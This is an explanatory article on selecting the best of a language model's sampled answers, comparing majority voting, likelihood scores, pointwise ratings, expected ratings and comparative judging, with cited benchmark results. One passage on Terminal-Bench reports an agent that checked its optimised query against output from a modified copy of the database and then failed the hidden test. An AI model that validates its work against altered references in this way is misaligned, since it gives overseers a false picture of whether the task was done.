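# Choosing the best of a model's own answers: comparing them or scoring each one alone

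## Background: many samples, one answer

A large language model can answer the same question many times, and its answers often differ. Best-of-n selection draws n answers, ranks them by some rule and returns the top one. The ranking can come from an outside source, for example unit tests that run a piece of code or a second model trained to score answers. It can also come from the model that wrote the answers, which researchers call self-evaluation or self-verification. The model may score each answer alone, or compare two or more and pick the best.

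The simplest use of self-evaluation is to choose which answer a user sees. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the example of an autocomplete tool, which should show a programmer a single completion and has no unit tests to choose it by. Self-evaluation also lets a model check its work in fields without an answer key, and the verdicts can serve as a training signal. For example, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained a single model both to write solutions and to judge pairs of them.

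### Why the answers differ

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the decoding software picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle it gives the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Since each token depends on everything before it, one different draw early on can lead the rest of the answer to use a different method or make a different mistake.

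Temperature and truncation control how much the answers vary. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so lowering T concentrates the draws on the most likely tokens and raising it spreads them more widely. Truncation removes unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus (top-p) sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

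The best temperature depends on how many tries the model gets. For a small version of OpenAI's programming model Codex, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best with one try per problem and 0.8 with a hundred. A higher temperature makes each answer less reliable, but it also makes the answers more varied, so a large set is more likely to include a correct one.

A *sample*, or candidate, is one complete answer drawn in this way, including any reasoning that the model writes before its final answer.

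### The gap between one try and many

Pass@1 is the chance that a single sample is correct. Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N samples is correct. To estimate it with less noise, Chen and colleagues drew a larger set of n samples per problem, counted the number c that passed the tests, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over problems, with k in the place of N. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sample subsets that contain no correct sample. If three of eight samples are correct, pass@1 comes to 3/8, or 0.375, pass@2 to 1 − 10/28, or 0.64, and pass@4 to 1 − 5/70, or 0.93. A tempting shortcut is to plug the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k. That gives only 0.85 for four draws, and it runs low on average.

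Pass@N is also the accuracy of a perfect selector, one that always finds a correct sample if the pool contains one. A selector that picks at random scores pass@1, so the most a selection rule can gain over random choice is the difference between the two. That difference was large in 2021, when a fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with one sample and 77.5% with a perfect choice among a hundred.

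Far stronger models still solve many more tasks in five attempts than in one. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a set of 66 software and systems tasks that an AI agent must complete in a real command line, with up to eight hours for each. On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves 58.2% of the tasks in a single attempt and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solves 57.9%, a difference well inside the margin of error. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* that pass@5 is 13.0 points higher than pass@1 for Astra and 20.9 points higher for Fable 5.1. That puts pass@5 at about 71% for Astra and 79% for Fable 5.1.

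So two models that look equal on one try differ noticeably on five. More of Fable 5.1's failures are on tasks it sometimes solves, so a good selector could improve its results on more tasks, about fourteen of the 66 compared with nine for Astra. Newer models have raised the single-run score, but the gap between one try and five still matters. The highest figure on Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page, 67.2% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, is lower than either model's pass@5, although the figures come from separate test runs and are only roughly comparable.

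A model judging its own work may not close the whole gap. Buvanesh and colleagues had Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro make eight attempts at each task in an earlier edition of the benchmark, then choose among summaries of those attempts. As it repeated the judging, its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below pass@8.

### One pool and the rules for choosing from it

An invented example makes the selection rules easier to compare. A model is asked eight times how many positive integers below 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, and 6 are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. Two samples don't subtract the overlap and get 52. Two others mistakenly include 100 and get 47. Sample 7 counts only 4 numbers in the overlap and gets 48.

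| Sample | Final answer | Length in tokens | Total log-probability | Log-probability per token | Score when judged alone (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 150 | −30.0 | −0.20 | 9 |
| 2 | 52 | 40 | −12.0 | −0.30 | 6 |
| 3 | 46 | 210 | −31.5 | −0.15 | 9 |
| 4 | 47 | 180 | −32.4 | −0.18 | 9 |
| 5 | 46 | 160 | −35.2 | −0.22 | 8 |
| 6 | 52 | 90 | −22.5 | −0.25 | 7 |
| 7 | 48 | 240 | −84.0 | −0.35 | 3 |
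| 8 | 47 | 200 | −38.0 | −0.19 | 8 |

**Majority vote** ignores the reasoning and counts final answers. If sample i ends in the answer $a_i$, the vote returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method under the name self-consistency. With 40 samples per question it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school word problems from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%.

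In the invented pool, 46 wins with three of the eight votes. An answer does not need a majority to win. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that voting can still select the correct answer when a model is usually wrong, if its wrong answers are scattered. If samples 4 and 8 had made the same mistake as samples 2 and 6, 52 would have won by four votes to three. Voting also requires final answers that can match. Two correct programs may have hardly a line in common, so a simple count does not work for code, let alone essays.

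**Sequence likelihood** is the probability that the model assigns to a whole sample. For a question x and a sample y of K tokens, the plain form multiplies the probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{K} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Every factor is at most 1, so the product shrinks as the text grows. In the pool it favours sample 2, which is forty tokens long and wrong. The model rates that sample about 300 million times as probable as sample 3, mostly because sample 3 explains itself at five times the length. The length-normalised form removes this penalty by averaging the logarithms:

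$$P_{\text{norm}}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

The result is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Sample 3 has the highest, at roughly 0.86 per token, and here it happens to be the right answer. With Codex, choosing by the mean did better than choosing at random, while choosing by the sum could do slightly worse than random.

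Picking the most likely sample and taking a majority vote can give different answers. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) distinguishes a complete transcript that is likely from an answer that many lines of reasoning support. An answer can get most of the votes even if each sample that reaches it is quite improbable as a text.

In **pointwise scoring**, a judge reads the question and one sample, with no other sample in view, and gives a number. The judge can score each sample M times and average the results, which takes M × N calls to the model for N samples. In self-evaluation, the judge is the model that wrote the samples. In the table, samples 1, 3 and 4 all get 9, so the rule picks one of them at random, which gives the right answer two times in three. Nothing in the prompt for sample 4 draws attention to its single miscounted number, because each step follows from the one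 before.

**Comparative judging** puts several samples into one prompt. It is called pairwise with two samples, groupwise with a few and listwise with the whole pool. The judge can pick a winner or score each sample while seeing the others. Samples 1 and 4, for example, differ only on whether there are 19 or 20 multiples of 5, so a judge that sees both need only settle whether 100 belongs in the count. A disagreement can show the judge where to look, but the judge may still decide wrongly, and if two samples share an error, as samples 2 and 6 do, comparing them won't reveal it. Eight samples form 28 pairs, so a pairwise method also needs a way to choose which pairs to judge and to combine the results. Singh and colleagues found that models judge their own samples much better in pairs than one by one.

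### Ranking within a question

A judge can look accurate overall and still be no help in choosing between answers to the same question. Suppose a judge scores ten samples for an easy question, nine of them correct, and ten for a hard question, two of them correct. It gives every sample for the easy question a 9 and every sample for the hard one a 4. Over all twenty samples, the correlation between score and correctness is 0.70, which most people would call good. But the scores within each question are identical, so the choice is random. A random choice is correct 90% of the time on the easy question and 20% on the hard one. The average is 55%, which equals pass@1, while a perfect selector would get both questions right.

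The judge's scores in this example reflect how hard each question is, but selection needs *within-question ranking*, the ability to order the samples for one question correctly. Buvanesh and colleagues measure this by *ranking error*, the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the incorrect sample scores at least as high as the correct one. Ties count as errors, so the judge above has a ranking error of 100%.

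Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, found that the best-calibrated of the rating methods they compared was the worst at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. They had nine open-weight models rate their own samples on four reasoning benchmarks. Asking for a bare 0 or 1 gave the best calibration, with stated confidence closest to the actual success rate after rescaling, but it rated the correct sample higher in only 52.2% of correct-incorrect pairs. Using the probability that the model assigned to the token "1" was less well calibrated but ranked 62.3% of the pairs correctly.

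The same weakness appears in a model's internal states. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict whether the answer the model was about to give was correct. They applied it to factual questions that Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B had each answered several times. The probe's confidence was far better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. But among answers to the same question, it scored a correct one above an incorrect one only about 65% of the time for Qwen and 64% for Ministral, where guessing would give 50%. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score did about as well as majority vote.

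An outside judge can have the same problem. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers that Llama models wrote to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate answers, each with a reference score for quality. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 within a prompt. Most of the variation in scores (74% for GPT-5 and 81% for the reference) was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt.

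Landesberg measures the practical result as *recovery*, the judge's gain over a random choice divided by a perfect judge's gain. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, partly because its scores were coarse. It used only about twenty distinct values and gave both answers the same score in two thirds of the pairs. Landesberg gives an example with four candidates whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the 0.90 answer, while a judge that rates all four equally gets about 0.74 on average, however well its scores track differences between prompts.

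## Scoring each sample alone

A program has to turn a pointwise judge's verdict on each sample into a number before it can rank the samples. The method matters a lot because a judge that sees only one sample at a time often gives many of them the same mark.

### One judgment, step by step

Singh and colleagues used typical prompts, and the model that wrote the solutions also judged them. For programming problems, they told the model to act as an expert code reviewer and trace the solution through test cases, including edge cases. The prompt then gave the problem, one solution, and a scale on which 10 meant correct and robust, 5 meant borderline and 1 meant incorrect. The model wrote out its reasoning and put a whole number from 1 to 10 between two tags, and a program extracted the number as that sample's score.

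The mathematics version tells the model to grade only the final answer, on a scale of confidence from 1 ("certainly incorrect") to 10 ("certainly correct"). An 8 means the answer is very likely right, but in the code version it could also mean that the solution is right but somewhat fragile.

Once each of the N samples has a score $s_i$, the rule returns

$$\hat{\imath} = \arg\max_{i} s_i$$

and it needs some way to break ties. If t samples share the top score and c of them are correct, a random pick among them is right with probability c/t. Ties further down don't affect the choice.

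### The probability of "True"

A judge doesn't have to write a rating at all. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question and an answer that it had written earlier, and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. They then read off the probabilities that the model assigned to the two options. They called the probability of the first one P(True). Later work often asks for "Yes" or "No" and rescales the two probabilities so that they sum to one, as *Operadic consistency* (2026) does:

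$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

The models in the 2022 experiments had up to 52 billion parameters and judged their own answers to trivia, arithmetic, word problems and coding tasks. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration. It did less to separate correct samples from incorrect ones, which selection depends on.

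Even so, the samples that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its samples in general. Kadavath and colleagues pooled all the questions in a task, so part of the difference may come from telling easy questions from hard ones. They also found that models of every size sorted the samples of smaller models more accurately. A better generator's samples are therefore harder to judge, because its mistakes are more plausible. Showing the model some of its other samples improved P(True) on short-answer tasks, but that is no longer pointwise judging.

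### Written ratings and ties

Most current judges write a rating, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. The weakness of this method is *saturation*, where most samples score at or near the top of the scale and the ratings no longer distinguish them.

Singh and colleagues describe a case from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. The task was to assign to each group the first element in a list that divides the group's size. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote sixteen solutions, four of them correct, and then scored them one by one. Twelve got 10 out of 10, but nine of those were wrong. Picking at random among the twelve would therefore give a correct solution 25% of the time, the same as picking at random among all sixteen.

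The tie-breaking rule picked the first solution in the list. That solution was wrong because it compared every group with every element, which gives the right output but takes too long on large inputs. A judge that traces a few small examples finds no error in such a program, and on this scale a program with no visible error scores 10.

On another problem, all sixteen solutions got 10 out of 10, although only one was correct. The rule picked it only because it was first in the list. On a third problem, fifteen solutions got full marks, and fourteen of them were correct. The other had an off-by-one error, but the rule picked it because it came first. The paper presents these problems as examples of how scoring can fail or succeed, so they don't show how often saturation occurs.

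In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had several models score pairs of responses written by other models or people, with each response in its own prompt. On a scale from 1 to 9, GPT-4o gave both responses the same score in 17% of pairs, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%. Both are well below the tie rate of two thirds that Landesberg found for GPT-5 in the Chatbot Arena test.

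A longer scale doesn't reliably reduce ties, because a judge can still use only a few of the available scores. When Wang, Zhang and Choi extended their scale to 99 points, Llama's tie rate fell to 24% but GPT-4o's rose to 20%.

Scores for summaries can also saturate. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) reports that a model judge's scores had become too bunched together to help pick the best summarisation model any longer. Those scores were used to compare models rather than samples for one question, but the scale fails in the same way.

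A judge can also use the whole scale and still rank the samples wrongly. On another LiveCodeBench problem, the only correct solution got 8 and an incorrect one got 10, so a better way of breaking ties wouldn't have changed the result.

### Expected ratings

When a model writes "8" under greedy decoding, 8 is only the most probable rating. The model has also assigned probabilities to 7, 9 and the rest, and the written score discards them. The *expected rating* uses them all:

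$$\bar{s} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} p(v_g)\,\phi(v_g)$$

Here $v_1, \ldots, v_G$ are the tokens that stand for the possible ratings, $p(v_g)$ is the probability of each token, and $\phi(v_g)$ is its numerical value. P(True) is the special case with two tokens, whose values are 1 and 0.

In the invented pool of eight samples, samples 5 and 8 both got an 8 when judged alone, although sample 5 gives the right answer, 46, and sample 8 gives 47. Suppose the judge's probabilities looked like this:

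| | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Written rating | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 8 | 8.2 |
| Sample 8 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 | 8 | 7.6 |

For sample 5 the sum is 0.15 × 7 + 0.55 × 8 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.05 × 10 = 8.2. For sample 8 it is 0.15 × 6 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.45 × 8 + 0.15 × 9 = 7.6. If these were the only two candidates, choosing by written rating would be random, while choosing by expected rating would pick the right one. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that two samples can share a most probable score and still differ in expected score. The difference helps only if the probabilities carry some information about correctness, since with the two rows swapped, the same method would have picked the wrong answer, 47.

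The probabilities behind a written rating usually do carry some extra information. Wang, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o score each response alone and counted ties as half a point. Using expected ratings instead of written ones raised its agreement with the benchmark's preferred response from 84.0% to 88.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, agreement rose from 72.2% to 79.3%. GPT-4o's written scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and in those pairs the expected rating favoured the preferred response 72% of the time. That is 22 points better than a coin toss, which adds 3.7 points across all pairs, so nearly all of GPT-4o's improvement came from breaking ties. Taubenfeld and colleagues saw a similar effect when models rated their own samples. The probability of a "1" ranked more pairs correctly than the written digit did.

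*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried expected ratings on much longer material, records of AI agents working on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier edition of the command-line benchmark. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged attempts that other models had made. The prompt showed two attempts at once and asked for a score for each, so the experiment tests how to read scores and is not evidence about judging samples in isolation.

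The judge's accuracy was how often it gave a successful attempt a higher score than a failed one at the same task. Written scores tied in 27% of comparisons, while expected scores never tied. Accuracy rose from 73.1% with one score token in the sum to 77.5% with twenty, the most probabilities Gemini's interface returned per token. The scale used letters instead of numbers so that the program could read each rating from a single token.

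One pair of attempts shows what happens to the ties. Claude Opus 4.5 had twice tried to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In the successful attempt, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared that output with the new query's. In the other, it took its reference output from a modified copy of the database, and its query later failed the hidden test. Gemini's reasoning mentioned the flaw, but often in mild terms.

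Kwok and colleagues ran the judgment 100 times. Written ratings from 1 to 5 favoured the right attempt 12 times and tied 88 times, or 56 correct choices if a coin toss settles the ties. Expected ratings were right 69 times and wrong 31 times on the same scale, and right 77 times on a scale with twenty levels. But they also produced confident-looking errors where the written ratings had only tied.

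Expected ratings have two practical problems. The first is that reasoning before the score makes the probabilities less informative, because the explanation has largely determined the rating by the time the judge gives it. When GPT-4o wrote a short explanation first, the standard deviation of the rating probabilities fell from 0.103 to 0.039, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Accuracy with expected ratings fell from 88.0% to 87.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 72.7% for Llama. The explanations were brief and mostly about ordinary chat responses, so these results don't show whether a judge should skip reasoning when checking a long proof.

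Research on models' confidence in their own answers suggests the same. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that once a model's reasoning has named an answer, the probabilities of the final answer options are heavily biased. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that read both images and text, and found that reasoning usually made token probabilities less calibrated, but made agreement between repeated samples better calibrated in all sixteen combinations of model and dataset that allowed the comparison. If the same holds for judgments, a judge that reasons at length will show its uncertainty mainly in how its verdicts vary between runs.

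The second problem is that many commercial models don't return token probabilities. In *Operadic consistency*, the probabilities needed to compute P(True) were available for only nine of twelve models. Kwok and colleagues worked around this for GPT-5.5 by passing its written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and using Gemini's token probabilities. Accuracy rose from 74.9% with GPT-5.5's written scores to 80.1%. Some of that gain may come from having a second model look at the attempts rather than from the finer scores.

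### Repeated scoring and separate criteria

Averaging repeated scores works without token probabilities if the judge's output varies from run to run. If the errors in different runs are independent, the variance of the average of M scores is proportional to 1/M. Averaging also breaks ties. For example, a sample that gets 10, 10, 9 and 10 ranks below one that gets four 10s.

In the Terminal-Bench test, averaging sixteen runs cut ties between written scores from 26.7% to 5.5%. With expected scores, accuracy rose from 74.7% for one run to 77.5% for sixteen. The test of score tokens also ended at 77.5%, so the two gains overlap and can't be added together. A single run with expected scores did about as well as sixteen averaged runs with written ones, so using expected scores takes much less computation where probabilities are available. Further runs brought smaller and smaller gains, because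 averaging can't remove an error that the judge makes every time.

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests purely pointwise scoring with heavy repetition. Several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote solutions to research-level mathematics problems, and each pool was meant to hold four correct solutions and five incorrect ones. Four open-weight judges scored every solution 64 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The solution with the highest average was correct between 61% and 72% of the time, depending on the judge, compared with 44% for a random choice. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the smaller judges, did best, but even with 576 calls per problem, more than a quarter of its choices were wrong.

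Another approach is to split the question "Is this attempt correct?" into separate checks, since a judge asked to combine them may judge by whichever one stands out. Kwok and colleagues asked separately whether an attempt met all the requirements, whether its output had the expected form, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure. Each criterion alone gave between 75.2% and 76.4% accuracy, and averaging all three gave 78.3%.

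For open-ended questions, a rubric can supply the criteria. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had judges assess answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria written for each question. If criterion k has weight $w_k$ and the judge's verdict on it is $z_k$, the response scores

$$r = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k\,\mathbb{1}[z_k = \text{True}]}{\sum_{k} \max(w_k, 0)}$$

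True-or-false verdicts on weighted criteria can add up to a graded score. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets only the first two gets 8 of 10 points, or 0.8.

Zhang and colleagues also tried rating each criterion from 0 to 10. This reduced ties in all eight settings but wasn't consistently more accurate. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, accuracy fell in all four of its settings. Some of the extra distinctions may have been noise, and breaking a tie is useful only when the judge has a real reason to prefer one response.

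Checking all the criteria in a single call saves money, but it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, more lenient, especially on criteria early and in the middle of the list. Giving the verdict before the explanation produced the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, which fits the finding that a short explanation can settle the score too early.

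Selecting responses by these scores worked better when there were more candidates. With GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the chosen response scored on average 7.8 points higher than a single response when there were four candidates and 17.2 points higher when there were forty, as graded by a separate, stronger model. Both the judge's scores and the final grades were based on rubrics, so the gain may be smaller when the judge isn't told what a good answer should contain.

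### Cost, thresholds and rejection

The number of judge calls in pointwise scoring grows in proportion to the number of samples. Sixteen samples take 16 calls, while comparing every possible pair would take 120. Scoring each sample eight times on each of three criteria raises the 16 calls to 384. A judge that gives only P(True) or a bare rating produces a token or two per call, whereas one that reasons first may write thousands.

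The calls don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time. Each prompt holds only one sample, which helps when samples are long, such as the full record of an agent's work. If a system has scored sixteen samples and later draws a seventeenth, it can score the new one with one more call and keep the first sixteen scores.

Because each answer is scored alone, a system can also compare scores across questions. It might send the questions whose best answers scored lowest to a person or a stronger model. Even a score that mostly reflects the question's difficulty can be useful for this purpose.

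A pointwise judge can also reject every sample. If none reaches a minimum score, the system can return nothing or draw more samples, whereas a judge that must choose between two wrong answers still picks one. In one LiveCodeBench problem that Singh and colleagues describe, two of the sixteen solutions were correct but scored only 3 and 4, and the rule chose an incorrect one that scored 6. With a minimum of 7, the system would have given no answer instead of a wrong one.

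A minimum score works only if the scores have a stable meaning. In the problem about groups, nine wrong solutions got full marks, so no cutoff on the ten-point scale would have removed them. Rescaling can help when the scores are probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on human feedback were badly calibrated on several tasks, and that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected their probabilities. A similar correction to P(True) would bring a 90% cutoff closer to a real 90% chance of being correct, but it wouldn't change the order of the samples.

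## Showing the model several samples at once

A judge that scores one sample at a time often gives a wrong answer the same high score as a correct one. Putting several samples for the same question into one prompt lets the judge look for differences between them, but its verdict on each sample then depends on which others are in the prompt.

### Forms of the prompt

In the shortest comparative prompt, a program labels the samples A, B, C and so on, and the judge replies with the letter of the best one. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used such a prompt for summaries in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, telling the model to output only the letter of the most concise and comprehensive summary. Because the verdict is a single token, a program can also read off the probability of each letter. A related prompt, called universal self-consistency, has the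 judge pick the sample that agrees best with the others.

A pairwise prompt can also let the judge decline to choose. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), the judge J sees samples $o^{(i)}$ and $o^{(j)}$ and returns

$$\text{Pref}_J(o^{(i)}, o^{(j)}) \in \{i, j, \varnothing\}$$

where ∅ means no preference. Two samples can both be right or both be wrong, and forcing a choice between them would add noise to the ranking. It might also make the judge spend more tokens looking for a difference that doesn't matter.

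Singh and colleagues asked for a rating of each sample instead. Their pairwise prompt is almost the same as their pointwise one, with the same ten-point scale, but it shows two solutions. The higher rating wins, and equal ratings count as a tie. Ratings give more information than a letter because they show whether a win is clear, such as 9 against 2, or narrow, such as 6 against 5. The judge can also give both solutions a low rating.

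Buvanesh and colleagues extended this prompt to larger groups, usually of four. The judge first compares the solutions, then reasons about their correctness and rates each one. One call therefore covers four samples, but the judging can become less accurate if the group is too large.

### The first experiments

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues still asked the model about one sample at a time, but included other samples in the prompt for context. They had the model answer a question five times at temperature 1, then listed all five answers in a prompt as "brainstormed ideas" and asked whether a particular one was true. For a question about the third president of the United States, the list had Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model had to judge whether "James Monroe" was true.

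Showing the model several samples at once, rather than one answer alone, clearly improved its judgments on arithmetic, trivia and filling in a missing word. The gain was smaller for programs and worked solutions to math problems.

Part of the gain may come from counting, since a list of short answers shows how often each one came up. In all six worked examples in one version of the prompt, the correct answers appeared three times out of five and the incorrect ones once. A model could learn from these examples to call an answer true if it is repeated. Repetition is harder to see among programs than among short answers.

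Ren and colleagues then compared having a model choose among its samples with having it judge each one separately. Google's PaLM-2 Large wrote and judged four answers to each question on two datasets, and OpenAI's GPT-3 did the same on one of them. In "Sample and Select", the prompt listed the answers as lettered options and the model picked one. In "Sample and Eval", each prompt contained one answer, and the score was the probability the model gave to "Yes", much like P(True). A variant of Sample and Eval also listed the other candidates, as Kadavath and colleagues had done. The models gave every verdict as a single token, without writing out any reasoning first.

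The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A fine-tuned GPT-3 graded the answers, and it matches human verdicts 90% to 95% of the time. PaLM-2 also summarised 1,000 Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The model that graded the summaries predicts human ratings only 71% of the time, so small differences in summary scores mean little.

*Accuracy* in this experiment is the share of questions on which the method selected a good sample. *Calibration-AUC* measures whether the score of the selected sample shows which questions the model got right. If $\hat{y}$ is the selected answer to question x and s is its score, then, leaving ties aside,

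$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x, \hat{y}) > s(x', \hat{y}') \;\big|\; \hat{y} \text{ correct},\ \hat{y}' \text{ incorrect}\big)$$

for two questions x and x′ drawn at random. A value of 50% means that the score carries no information, and a lower value means that it tends to be higher for wrong answers. Despite the name, the measure depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them doesn't change it. It compares different questions, which matters when a system must decide whether to answer at all. A method can select the right sample every time it is available and still have an AUC of 50%.

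| Method | PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA: accuracy | AUC | GPT-3 on TruthfulQA: accuracy | AUC | PaLM-2 on TL;DR: accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 48.23 | 39.80 | 67.19 | 40.50 | 65.80 | 49.75 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 52.75 | 50.09 | 67.19 | 42.06 | 69.40 | 53.20 |
| Sample and Select | 58.26 | 53.17 | 72.24 | 47.97 | 70.20 | 46.65 |
| Sample and Eval | 59.12 | 73.79 | 67.83 | 48.47 | 68.70 | 52.34 |
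| Sample and Eval, other candidates shown | 59.00 | 68.78 | 68.48 | 51.36 | 70.20 | 55.19 |

Comparing answers beat judging them separately in some tests but not others. With PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA, separate judgments led by 0.9 points, or seven questions out of 817. With GPT-3, comparison led by 4.4 points, or 36 questions. On the summaries, comparison led by 1.5 points. When PaLM-2 first critiqued and revised each of its TruthfulQA answers, separate judgments led again, 66.3% to 64.9%. The order of the options explains little of this inconsistency, since averaging PaLM-2's choices over all 24 possible orders raised accuracy by only about half a point on each dataset.

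Comparison beat both likelihood baselines in all three settings, by 0.8 to 5.5 points over the better one. Separate judging did so less reliably. It beat length-normalised likelihood by 6.4 points with PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA but by only 0.6 with GPT-3, and it did slightly worse on the summaries. Plain likelihood had an AUC of about 40% on TruthfulQA, so it tended to be higher when the selected answer was wrong. That may be because common misconceptions are also likely text.

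Listing the other candidates while the model judged each answer separately changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.5 points. Ren and colleagues removed duplicate answers before judging, so the lists didn't show how often each answer came up. If the earlier gain came partly from counting repeated answers, the effect should be smaller here.

### Several right answers, or none

Comparison's clearest weakness in the table is its AUC, which is 53% for PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA, against 74% for separate judgments. One cause is what Ren and colleagues call *probability dispersion*. The probabilities of the letters add up to 1, so when several answers are right, the probability is split among them.

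Suppose a judge sees samples 1, 2, 4 and 7 from the invented pool, with final answers of 46, 52, 47 and 48, and gives sample 1, the only correct one, a probability of 0.8. If samples 3 and 5, which also reach 46, replace samples 2 and 7, the three correct samples share that 0.8 and each gets about 0.27. The chosen answer is still as likely to be correct, but the winning sample's score is a third of what it was.

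Dispersion can change the winner. If the judge splits 0.6 evenly among the three correct samples and gives 0.4 to sample 4, each correct sample gets 0.2 and sample 4 wins, even though it is wrong. Similar candidates in an election can split the vote in the same way. Removing duplicates helps, but it misses answers that say the same thing in different words. Ren and colleagues also replaced the normalised probability with the raw score behind it. The 53% in the table includes both remedies.

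Even if every sample is wrong, the probabilities add up to 1, so one wrong answer can get most of the total. Ren and colleagues therefore added "None of the above" as an extra option. The method still returns the best of the original samples, but it treats that sample as probably wrong when the extra option gets a high probability. PaLM-2's AUC on TruthfulQA rose from 53.2% to 72.6%, and its accuracy changed by a single question. On the summaries, the AUC rose only from 46.7% to 49.5%, no better than chance.

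Kadavath and colleagues had found earlier that replacing the last choice in existing multiple-choice questions with "none of the above" sharply reduced both accuracy and calibration. Their largest model seemed biased against choosing that option, even after 20 worked examples. The two results are compatible, because the model never has to choose the option in the later experiment. The probability it gives the option can be too low on every question and still be higher on those where every sample is wrong.

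The two formats can also be combined. In the hybrid method of Ren and colleagues, the model first chooses among the lettered samples:

$$\hat{y} = y_r, \quad r = \arg\max_i\, p(c_i \mid x, \{y\})$$

where $c_i$ is the letter of sample $y_i$. The method then discards the letter's score, shows the winner to the model alone, and computes

$$s = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, \hat{y}) - p(c_{\text{none}} \mid x, \{y\})$$

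The final score subtracts the probability the model gave to "None of the above". If the model accepts the winning answer with a probability of 0.7, the final score is 0.6 when "None of the above" had a probability of 0.1, and 0.2 when it had 0.5. The method takes two calls, one to choose and one to score, while judging four samples separately takes four.

On TruthfulQA, the hybrid gave PaLM-2 the highest AUC of any method, 75.3%, with an accuracy of 58.1%. Separate judging was close, at 73.8% and 59.1%. GPT-3 gained more from the combination, though its programming interface didn't allow the researchers to test the extra option. Without that option, the hybrid kept the 72.2% accuracy of comparison but had an AUC of only 51.7%, so its final score was almost useless for deciding when to withhold an answer.

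### Why a comparison could help

Singh and colleagues argue that scores given in isolation have no common scale. They cite choice models such as Bradley–Terry, which assigns each item a hidden strength and predicts the winner of a pair from the difference in their strengths. Adding the same amount to every strength leaves all the predictions unchanged, so choices alone can't reveal the absolute level. This limits what can be learned from comparisons, but a judge may still be able to use a rating scale consistently.

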